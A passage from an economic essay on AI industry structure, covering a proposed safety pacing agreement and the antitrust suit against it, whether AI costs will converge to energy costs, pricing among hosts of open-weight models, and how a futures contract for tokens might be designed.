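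Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, responded favourably in public. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

Critics saw commercial motives. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, thought the American giants would love to stop competing with one another and be protected from China. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accused the companies of wanting "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs from one country would set the speed limit for everybody.

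Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubted that an AI cartel would form. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted no part of one, and she thought technology executives were cutthroat competitors by nature. Her first reason is stronger. Iran and Iraq stayed in OPEC together through eight years of war, so hatred between producers doesn't rule out a cartel. Large producers outside the agreement are a more serious obstacle, as shale companies were for OPEC. Meta or the Chinese labs could keep improving their models while the others slowed down.

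The comparison with OPEC also misdescribes what Amodei proposed. OPEC limits how much its members sell, while a pacing agreement would limit how fast models improve. Amodei compared his proposal to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Labs that used less computing power for training could use it to serve customers, and more tokens on the market would push the price down. The labs could still gain, because a model that stays current for longer has more time to earn back what it cost to train. But a slower race would also give rivals outside the agreement time to catch up, and models that are more alike are harder to sell at a premium. The agreement could therefore raise or lower profits.

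### What competition law allows

In practice, American antitrust law does not reach OPEC. The International Association of Machinists, a trade union, sued it for price fixing in the late 1970s, and the courts dismissed the case. The appeals court held that judges should not rule on the official acts of foreign governments. The Texas quotas were lawful because the state imposed them. Private companies that agree among themselves to limit output have neither protection.

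Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat an outright agreement between competitors to fix prices or output as illegal, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which grew out of the *Standard Oil* ruling of 1911, by weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

Safety does not clearly count as one of those benefits. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason regulators may have no power to trade competition for safety. Most contributors opposed a special exemption for AI companies and would welcome guidance from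 the antitrust agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. One noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Amodei had asked the government only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

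On 18 September four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the companies in California on behalf of all paying customers. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption.

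*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs have no internal documents and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. But agreeing in public that everyone ought to slow down falls short of a commitment to do so. The plaintiffs' better evidence may be the statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Its strength depends on what they were working on, because shared methods for testing models would be much easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development.

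Neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Zuckerberg had declined to coordinate for reasons close to the plaintiffs' own. A lab can also slow down by itself without breaking section 1, which applies only to agreements. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

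### Who is left after a bust

An industry can also become concentrated without any agreement between firms. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US communications regulator from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railways could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The history of the railways supports his argument. The United States went through three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at the peak in the early 1870s construction accounted for nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Bankers merged the failed lines into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

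Shale followed the same course more slowly, and with less effect on the price. Most of the companies that went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 stayed in business under new owners. The largest mergers came years later. Occidental bought Anadarko for $38 billion in 2019, and after the pandemic crash Chevron and ConocoPhillips bought two sizeable shale producers. ExxonMobil agreed to buy Pioneer, one of the biggest, for about $60 billion in October 2023, when Brent was around $90 a barrel and Pioneer was financially sound. The largest companies grew mostly by buying successful rivals, and only occasionally by buying failed ones.

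Size didn't protect the buyers from bad timing, either. ExxonMobil had bought the gas producer XTO near the top of an earlier boom, and in 2020 it wrote off nearly $20 billion, largely on XTO's gas fields. The mergers gave no company control of the oil price, because ExxonMobil still pumps only a few per cent of the world's oil. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission barred Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, from ExxonMobil's board, alleging that he had tried to coordinate output with other American producers and with OPEC. He denied the allegation, and the commission lifted the ban in 2025.

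Consolidation would probably come faster in AI than in shale. A bankrupt shale company's wells still hold oil, so its creditors can wait for a better price. A failing lab's models go out of date within months and its researchers can leave at any time, so its owners would have to sell quickly. The most likely buyers are the big technology companies, which have funded much of their construction with profits from other businesses. They would gain more power over prices than ExxonMobil did, because only a few companies make leading models to begin with.

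*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a similar warning. Earlier booms left behind infrastructure whose benefits spread widely, but the post finds that the conditions for this are missing in AI, whether the owners prosper or a bust leads to consolidation. The one exception it allows is open-weight models, which could survive a crash as "stranded assets" for others to build on, much as the shale wells kept producing after their first owners had lost their money.

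## Altman's claim that the cost of AI will fall to the cost of energy

On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate's commerce committee that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy". Senator Ted Budd had asked how federal policy could help AI companies build in the United States. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Altman replied that robots would eventually make chips and network equipment, which would keep getting cheaper, but that "an electron is an electron", so the supply of AI would come to depend on the supply of energy. Altman has a stake in this because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of power and he has invested heavily in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion.

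In July 2025 Altman said the industry looked about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2026, at an infrastructure summit run by the investment firm BlackRock, he predicted that intelligence would become a utility like water and that people would "buy it from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He still wanted it to be too cheap to meter, but admitted that the phrase hadn't quite worked for the energy industry. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had used the phrase about electricity in 1954, and most people took him to mean nuclear power. Uranium turned out to be cheap, but reactors cost so much to build that nuclear electricity never was. AI now has a similar problem, because electricity is cheap but chips are expensive.

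### The cost of a million tokens

A company that runs a model on its own chips can work out the cost of a million tokens as follows:

> (hourly capital charge + kilowatts × electricity price + other hourly costs) ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

The hourly capital charge is the price of the hardware spread over the hours it will last. Utilisation is the share of the chip's capacity used for paid work. The formula leaves out the cost of training the model.

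If an AI chip with its share of the server and network equipment costs $40,000, then over five years, or 43,800 hours, the hardware costs 91 cents an hour. Analysts have put Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips at around $3 million, or about $42,000 a chip. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, told the same Senate hearing that his company ran more than 250,000 chips on 360 megawatts, or about 1.44 kilowatts each. That is about twice what one of Nvidia's H100 chips draws by itself, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what large American industrial customers pay, the electricity costs just under 12 cents an hour.

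The remaining inputs are rougher assumptions. The building, repairs and staff are assumed to cost 20 cents an hour, and the chip to generate 5 million tokens an hour at full load, with half of its capacity in paid use. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that the chips it used to generate answers averaged about 6.7 million tokens an hour each, so 5 million is plausible for a model the size of DeepSeek's.

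| | Dollars per hour | Cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.913 | 36.5 |
| Electricity | 0.115 | 4.6 |
| Building, repairs, staff | 0.200 | 8.0 |
| Total | 1.228 | 49.1 |

Electricity is about 9% of the total cost, and 11% of the cost of hardware and electricity alone. If the buyer also pays 10% interest on the hardware, the capital charge rises to about $1.20 and electricity's share of the two costs falls below 9%. A chip that cost the same but used 2 kilowatts would raise that share to about 15%.

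A larger model would produce fewer tokens an hour, so each would cost more. Electricity's share of the cost would stay the same, because hardware and electricity costs per token would rise by the same proportion. That share depends on the cost of hardware per watt, which is about $28 in this example. Five years of electricity for that watt costs $3.50, so hardware would have to become about eight times cheaper for electricity to make up half of their combined cost.

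Industry totals also show that electricity costs much less than capital investment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would have cost $39 billion. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in the same year, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because much of that money went on capacity for later years. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 allows a better comparison. It projects $4 trillion of spending by 2030, as Morales (2026) reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, and 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity. That is $33 a watt, including buildings, although some of the money may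 go on replacing older servers.

Electricity makes up roughly a third of an aluminium smelter's costs, and owners build smelters wherever power is cheap. Data-centre companies spend only a tenth of their budgets on electricity, so they care less about its price than about how soon they can get it.

### What the claim needs

For AI to sell at close to the cost of its energy, chip makers would have to compete hard, hardware would have to last, data centres would have to stay busy, and models would have to be interchangeable. The first two conditions determine electricity's share of the cost. This table varies them in turn, along with the price of power, and leaves out the costs of buildings and staff.

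| | Hardware, dollars per hour | Electricity, dollars per hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.91 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Power costs 16 cents | 0.91 | 0.23 | 20% |
| Hardware lasts ten years | 0.46 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Hardware costs a quarter as much | 0.23 | 0.12 | 34% |
| A quarter of the price and ten years | 0.11 | 0.12 | 50% |

As a rough guess, competition among chipmakers could by itself cut chip prices to a quarter of their current level, because Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross margin. Electricity would still be only a third of the cost of AI. For it to reach half, Altman's robots would also have to halve the cost of making the hardware.

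The ten-year chip life is harder to believe. *tokens too cheap to meter* (jyn, 2026) estimates that chips' energy efficiency doubles about every two years. Suppose that every two years a new chip does twice the work for the same price and the same power. After six years, the newest chip does eight times as much work as the old one. If its price is spread over six years, the new chip costs 88 cents an hour to own and run, or 11 cents for the work the old chip does in an hour. The old chip's electricity alone costs 11.5 cents an hour, so the owner would save money by replacing it. If hardware cost a quarter as much, replacement would save money after four years, so cheaper hardware makes it worth replacing chips sooner to save power. Chips could be both cheap and useful for ten years only if progress in efficiency slowed sharply, so Altman's forecast suits a mature industry much better than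 one that is still improving quickly.

Better energy efficiency also weakens the claim more directly. If a new chip does the same work at the same price with half the power, electricity becomes a smaller part of the cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips were improving by about 40% a year in work per watt and 30% a year in work per dollar. At those rates, electricity's share slowly shrinks. To reverse that trend, robots would have to cut the cost of hardware faster than engineers cut its power use.

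The essay by jyn forecasts that tokens will be as cheap as electricity within the decade, and gives good evidence that AI is getting much cheaper. Updates to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, improved energy efficiency by about 40% in 15 months. Intel got 2.4 times the output from the same hardware after one round of software improvements. Comparing charts from 2025 and 2026, jyn finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks fell about a hundredfold, although the price per token of the best models hasn't fallen consistently. But software that gets more tokens out of the same chip in the same hour cuts the hardware and electricity costs of each token by the same proportion, so tokens could become a hundred times cheaper this way while electricity remained a tenth of the total cost.

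Energy doesn't set a fixed minimum price for an AI answer. Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would cover some 37,000 such queries. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task had recently been falling at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, long chains of reasoning and tasks carried out by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Total demand has therefore kept rising, and electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025.

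Utilisation barely changes electricity's share of the cost, but it greatly affects how far the total cost is above the cost of energy. In the example, the cost per million tokens falls from 49 cents to 25 at full load and rises to 98 cents at a quarter of full load. Electricity's share is slightly lower at a quarter of full load, because an idle chip draws less power but costs just as much to own. Demand follows people's working hours, so a company that wants to keep its chips busy at night needs customers in other time zones or work that can wait, and it usually has to sell that work at a discount.

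The last condition is about price, whereas Altman spoke only of cost. A lab with a better model than its rivals can charge more than its costs however cheap the hardware becomes. Altman's comparison with water and electricity fits this part of the argument poorly. A household usually gets its electricity through one company's wires, often at a price a regulator has approved. A lab whose model had become interchangeable with others would also charge by usage, but its customers could switch, and no regulator would guarantee it a return on its data centres.

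### When power is scarce

Altman also said that energy would limit how much AI people could have, and this part of his forecast is closer to coming true. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, double what they use now, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency used satellite images to count 93 large AI data centres under construction, which together will need about 50 gigawatts, roughly Great Britain's peak demand.

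Most of the difficulty is in delivering the power. O'Sullivan (2026) explains in *Data centers and AI* that a developer can build a data centre in two or three years, but a high-voltage line or a substation takes about twice as long. Manufacturers used to deliver large transformers in 6 to 12 months and now take 24 to 48. Intrator told the Senate that it would get harder to find power on the scale AI companies want, because they were using up the existing grid's spare capacity. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that local and state permits usually took his company six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24.

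Electricity is such a small part of AI companies' costs that they can afford to pay far more than usual for it. Suppose a shortage lets the owner of the chip in the example rent it out for $2 an hour. After $0.91 for hardware and $0.20 for other costs, $0.89 is left to pay for 1.44 kilowatt-hours. The owner could pay up to $0.62 a kilowatt-hour, nearly eight times the normal price, and still break even. Power would then account for 44% of the cost of running the chip. The cost of AI could thus approach the cost of energy in a way Altman didn't intend, through a rise in energy prices.

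Most of that premium would go to whoever already has a power connection, rather than to the power companies, which generally sell to large customers at regulated rates or under long contracts. Bitcoin miners were among the first to benefit, because they had spent years securing large supplies of power. In July 2025 CoreWeave, which had started as a cryptocurrency miner, agreed to pay about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner with about 1.3 gigawatts of power. That is about $7 a watt, twice the cost of five years' electricity in the example, though some of the price was for buildings and hosting contracts. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down in October because they thought the price was too low.

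Delay is expensive for the same reason. A 100-megawatt site would hold about 69,000 of the example's chips, worth $2.8 billion. If they sat without power for a year, the owner would lose a fifth of their five-year working life, worth about $560 million. That is eight times the site's annual electricity bill of $70 million.

This explains why developers in the United States are building their own gas power stations, even though that is usually a worse way to get electricity. A grid can cover for a broken generator and smooth out sudden changes in demand. A data centre off the grid has to keep spare generators, and the IEA calculates that it needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand. If a gas plant cost $2,500 a kilowatt (an invented but plausible figure) and the owner built 50% extra capacity, it would add about $5,400 to the cost of each $40,000 chip, and the plant would outlast several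 generations of chips. However, gas turbines are scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that building a plant on site is always faster than waiting for a grid connection. It expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Flexible grid connections could work faster. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. Better grid technology and rules that allow more flexible connections could bring up to 1,600 gigawatts of them onto the grid in the near term, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Under a flexible connection, a data centre might agree to cut its use during the few hours when the grid is most strained. At $2 an hour, switching a chip off for 50 hours a year costs $100 in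 lost rent, while waiting a year for a full connection wastes $8,000 of the chip's value. Operators whose customers expect instant answers can't always switch off on request, but they can move training runs or other work that isn't urgent.

The price of energy also depends partly on how much of it AI uses. Altman told Senator John Curtis at the hearing that enough new power stations would stop AI from raising other people's electricity bills and might even lower them, according to *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*, from Curtis' office. He expected most of the new supply in the short term to come from natural gas. The IEA agrees that a new data centre can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because it spreads the cost of power stations and lines over more sales, but it can raise them where supply is tight. Smith said Microsoft had asked regulators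 to increase its own rates at a 400-megawatt site in Wisconsin so that its neighbours wouldn't pay for the grid improvements. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reported that the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas shipments and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, so gas has become a less dependable source of cheap power since Altman spoke.

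High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is in short supply as well as power, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. This makes hardware more expensive, which lowers electricity's share of the cost. Scarce power also raises chip prices, because a company with a fixed power supply will pay more for a chip that produces more tokens from each megawatt.

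Both shortages make a price war between AI labs less likely for now, because a lab without spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. The shortage of power also protects companies that already have it from newcomers, who must wait in the queue for a grid connection or pay an existing holder for theirs.

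## Open-weight models sold by many hosts

Scarce chips and power discourage a price war between the labs, but companies that sell the same open-weight model already undercut one another. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, so any company with enough chips can become a host, running the model and selling access to it. Because every host starts with the same parameters, access to an open-weight model is the nearest thing to a true commodity in AI.

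GLM-5.3 is a typical case. Z.ai, a Chinese lab also known as Zhipu, released it in August 2026 for programming and long tasks carried out by AI agents. In late November, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of the competing hosts, listed 49 offers on its *Z.ai* page for the model. The table groups some of the offers by price, in dollars per million tokens. Repeated input is text that the host has already processed and cached, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

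| Offers | New input | Repeated input | Output | Tokens written per second | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 106 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 1.90 | 60 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.60 | 74–79 | 8% |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.07–0.26 | 4.40 | 44–191 | 19% |
| 5 | 2.10 | 0.21–0.40 | 6.60 | 98–224 | 1% |

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 28 offers from 24 hosts. The most expensive output cost nearly five times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive new input cost 30 times as much. A blended price for input and output varied 21-fold, and the cost of completing one of the test tasks ranged from $0.45 to $34.52. Two cargoes of the same crude, loaded at the same port in the same week, would not differ nearly that much in price.

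Twelve of the 49 offers cost exactly $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, and 29 each set both prices at a single percentage of those figures, between 40% and 150%. Galaxy, an investment company with stakes in compute trading, found the same pattern for other models in *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*. Six hosts of the previous version, GLM-5.2, including its developer, Z.ai, charged $1.40 for input. Six hosts of another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, charged exactly the same prices as its developer, Moonshot. Hosts seem to start from the developer's price and decide how far to depart from it.

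### What explains the gaps

Much of the apparent gap comes from how hosts divide the bill between input and output, so which host is cheaper depends on the task. An agent working on a software project might resend 90,000 tokens that the host has already processed, add 10,000 new ones and get 2,000 back. The host in the third row of the table would charge 1.5 cents for this, and the one in the second row 2.3 cents. For a 10,000-token report written from a 2,000-token request, the third-row host would charge 3.6 cents and the second-row host 2.0 cents.

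In early December, one host had 23% of the traffic on OpenRouter's Z.ai page for GLM-5.2 while charging $5.80 per million output tokens, a third more than the usual price. But it charged less than a cent per million input tokens, and agents use far more input than output.

Customers can pay different amounts at hosts with the same list prices. Two hosts of GLM-5.3 both charged $1.40 per million tokens for new input and $0.26 for repeated input, but customers paid an average of $0.29 per million input tokens at one and $1.08 at the other. The first host found 97% of its input in the cache, while the second, which had hardly any traffic, found only 28%.

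Speed only partly explains which hosts get the traffic. The five offers at $6.60 are mostly for faster answers, and they attract about 1% of the traffic. The cheapest host generates 106 tokens a second, close to the median of 110 among the twelve that charge the usual price. Buyers do avoid very slow hosts. One host of GLM-5.2 charged only $1.00 for output but got 0.2% of the traffic. It ran at six tokens a second, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than five minutes.

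Reliability matters more to some buyers. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* (2026) compares eight hosts of a DeepSeek model. Baseten and DigitalOcean both finish a task in about 13 minutes, but Baseten charges $4.95 and DigitalOcean $2.20. DigitalOcean failed 9.3% of requests, while Baseten failed none. Routing software makes a host's reliability less valuable because it can send a failed request to another host. According to OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page (October 2026), rerouting raised the share of successful GLM-5.3 requests from 95.68% to 99.78% over a day.

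Prices for DeepSeek's model vary less than those for GLM-5.3. The most expensive host costs 2.8 times as much per task as the cheapest, which is DeepSeek itself at $1.77, and two others are within about 5% of DeepSeek. A lab that sells its own model cheaply leaves other hosts little room to charge more. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, varies little between hosts. All eight hosts of DeepSeek's model accept a million tokens, as do 25 of the 28 GLM-5.3 offers.

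Buyers find it hardest to judge whether a host is running the model faithfully. Many hosts store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8. Galaxy says this yields 1.8 times as many tokens from the same hardware but can make the model less accurate. Artificial Analysis checks for this loss of accuracy by running three sets of test questions through each host and comparing the scores with those of a reference version. For GLM-5.3, 22 of the 25 offers it had tested scored between 95% and 99% of the reference. The other three scored 77%, 73% and 67%, and the one at 67% was the most expensive of all.

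Small differences in score probably mean little. In OpenRouter's October tests, Baseten's 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 did better on science questions than its 8-bit version. Z.ai's own service scored highest of the nine offers shown on the science test and lowest on a tool-use test. But a buyer who cannot tell an efficient host from a careless one has a reason to stay with a familiar name at the usual price. Some buyers also need their data to stay in Europe, where OpenRouter offers only two hosts of GLM-5.3. One is Mistral, a French lab that trains competing models and charges 10% more than the usual price for GLM-5.3.

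OpenRouter's default setting also softens competition. According to Galaxy, it divides requests between hosts in proportion to one over the square of the price. A host that charges half as much as a rival gets four times the traffic, but the rival still gets some, whereas an undercut water seller in Bertrand's model would lose every customer. If a host is too small to affect the market as a whole, and has a cost per token of *c* and a price of *p*, its profit is proportional to (*p* − *c*)/*p*², which is highest when *p* = 2*c*. A host with a cost of $1 would earn the most by charging $2, and 11% less at either $1.50 or $3.

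This rule would therefore support a gross margin of 50% even with dozens of identical sellers. Galaxy reports that hosts earn 45–50%. The match is partly luck, because buyers can tell OpenRouter to choose the cheapest host and many companies buy from hosts directly. If OpenRouter used the cube of the price, the most profitable price for a host would fall to one and a half times cost.

### Batching and the advantage of heavy traffic

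To write one token, a chip has to fetch the active part of the model from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. With batching, the chip can fetch that part once and write the next token for each of a hundred waiting requests. The table is based on a fetch time of 10 milliseconds plus a tenth of a millisecond per request (both invented figures), and a chip rental price of $2.74 an hour, the July price that Galaxy gives for an Nvidia H100.

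| Requests in the batch | Time per round | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per hour, all users | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 0.36 million | $7.69 |
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 3.3 million | $0.84 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 18 million | $0.15 |
| 300 | 40 ms | 25 | 27 million | $0.10 |

Processing requests in big batches is cheaper but slows the output each user gets, so fast answers cost more. In Galaxy's example, one model sells for $0.56 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second and $4 at 125, on the same hardware.

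A host can run batches of 100 only if it has about 100 requests in progress for each chip. Heavy traffic is also proportionally steadier. If requests arrive independently and a host has 100 in progress on average, the number typically varies by about 10 either way. To be safe, the host needs capacity for about 120, so its chips are 83% full on average. If it has 10,000 in progress, the number varies by about 100, so it needs capacity for 10,200 and uses 98% of it on average. Traffic still falls at night, even for large hosts.

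A few percentage points of utilisation can decide whether a host makes money. In Galaxy's example, a host rents a chip for $2.74 an hour, generates up to 3.6 million tokens an hour and sells them at $0.90 per million. It takes in $3.24 an hour if the chip is always busy, breaks even at 85% utilisation and loses $1.12 an hour at 50%. Hosts therefore sell spare time at a discount. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* price list halves the usual price for customers who can wait up to 24 hours. Some hosts also rent chips to one customer by the month and use them to serve others while that customer is idle.

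Large models raise the scale a host needs. DeepSeek spreads its model over groups of 32 chips for reading prompts and 144 for writing answers. At $40,000 a chip, one group of each would cost about $7 million, and a host would need enough traffic to keep all the chips busy. That shuts out very small hosts, but $7 million is trivial next to the cost of training a leading model, and doubling the chips after that won't make tokens much cheaper. American refining was similar around 1900, when economies of scale had closed the 200-barrel plants but left room for many owners.

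Better software doesn't give a host a lasting advantage either. Galaxy found that one technique for writing answers faster took one to two months to reach the free programs that most hosts can use, while an earlier improvement had taken 11 to 16 months. Licence fees could become a more important cost. According to a September report by the research firm Rhodium, summarised in 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), cloud platforms usually pay nothing to the Chinese labs whose models they host. Moonshot is seeking 30% of the platforms' revenue. A host that gave up 30% would have to charge 43% more than its other costs to break even, and since every licensed host would face the same fee, the price could not stay below that level for long.

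### Open and closed models

Competition among hosts keeps open models cheap. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo compared MiniMax M2.5, which they called the most used Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax's model cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Anthropic's cost $25, nearly 22 times as much.

That comparison set a cheap model against one of the most expensive. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis by The Stochastic Parrot, covered 358 models on OpenRouter and found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones on 7 November, with no clear trend since 2023. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same work, so Rhodium compared the cost of a standard task. The leading Chinese models mostly completed it for $0.04 to $0.50, and Claude's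 top tier for $2 to $4.

The gap is smaller in the middle of the market. On 29 October, *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $10 for output, 2.3 times the usual price of GLM-5.3 and seven times its lowest price. Moonshot was charging the same $10 for its own Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some open models also outperform closed ones. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in September by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' main index, against 44 for xAI's Grok 4.6 and 41 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

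Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open models limit what the labs can charge. A company can change AI suppliers by editing a line of configuration, whereas people stay on a social network because their friends are on it. If the leading labs raised their prices together, many customers would move to a slightly weaker open model that dozens of hosts sell near cost.

The most a closed model's owner can charge is the open model's price plus whatever the better model's extra quality is worth to the buyer. Suppose a firm checks contracts with an open model that costs $0.50 a contract and gets 90% of them right, while a closed model gets 95% right, and each mistake costs the firm $40. The closed model prevents an average of $2 worth of mistakes per contract, so its owner can charge up to $2.50. If the open model improves to 94%, the limit falls to $0.90. Open models can therefore limit a closed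 model's price even when it costs several times as much as they do, and the limit depends mainly on the quality gap.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that gap is usually worth little, because their own procedures and data, not the model, hold most organisations back. Spending figures suggest that buyers disagree, at least for some of their work. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which found that open models' share of the tokens companies use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Those figures imply that companies used to pay about 1.9 times as much for a closed token as for an open one, and now pay about 5.6 times as much.

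Zhang Youyu, a Peking University researcher whom 李 interviewed, thinks the market has split between OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the difficult work, and Chinese models, which get bulk jobs that customers won't pay much for, such as collecting and processing web pages. The limit does bind for bulk jobs. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its spending on tokens by 90% by sending suitable requests to open models, according to Galaxy.

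One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European AI laboratory, replied that Chinese open models were falling further behind. The reader cited tests of DeepSeek V4 by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. CAISI found that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report, including a software engineering test and a hacking test, but that it cost less than other models of similar ability. If the quality gap is widening, the leading labs can charge more however cheap the open models are.

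The limit also depends on open-weight labs continuing to publish good models, and some now want more money for them. 钛媒体's *免费的代价* reports that Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are using their open licences to charge for their models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would rather not rely on these companies, and want a coalition of middle-sized countries to fund a shared open model, one or two steps behind the best, to keep the labs' prices in check.

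### What made crude oil tradable

Crude oil varies too. Refiners care most about its density and sulphur content, because light oil yields more petrol and sulphur is expensive to remove. They measure density by API gravity, a scale on which lighter oils have higher numbers. The West Texas Intermediate (WTI) futures contract, which the New York Mercantile Exchange launched in 1983, lets the seller deliver any oil with an API gravity of 37 to 42 and no more than 0.42% sulphur. The seller has to deliver 1,000 barrels at Cushing, Oklahoma, in a stated month.

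A grade of oil can stay in use after the supply it is named after declines, as Brent has. As output from the Brent field shrank, the price-reporting agency Platts let sellers deliver other North Sea crudes instead, starting with Forties and Oseberg in 2002, and in 2023 it added an American crude, WTI Midland. Buyers and sellers price most other crudes at a premium or discount to a benchmark. A refinery that buys heavy, high-sulphur oil can use Brent futures to protect itself against most price changes, because the two prices usually move together.

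A token contract has to fix more than an oil contract does:

| What the contract must fix | WTI crude | Inference | Effect on the price of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Gravity and sulphur | The model's ability, and how faithfully the host runs it | Closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones |
| Speed | No equivalent | Tokens per second for each user | $0.56 or $4 for the same model |
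| Mix | No equivalent | New input, repeated input and output | Can reverse which of two hosts is cheaper |
| Delivery | Month and place | At once or within a day | Half price for waiting |

Prices can also vary with the time of day. Since August, DeepSeek has charged $1.32 for the output of its small V4 Flash model at busy hours, up from $0.28, according to Blanco. Galaxy counts 18 versions of a single model, from three levels of numerical precision, two context lengths and three speeds, and notes that a new leading model appears about every 41 days. A contract for a named model would soon cover something few people wanted. *The Birth of a New Commodity Class*, by The Grid, a company that hopes to run an exchange for inference, therefore recommends a contract that sets minimum levels of ability and speed and lets the seller choose the model. Corn futures work this way, specifying 5,000 bushels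 of No. 2 Yellow from any farm.

### Two designs for a token contract

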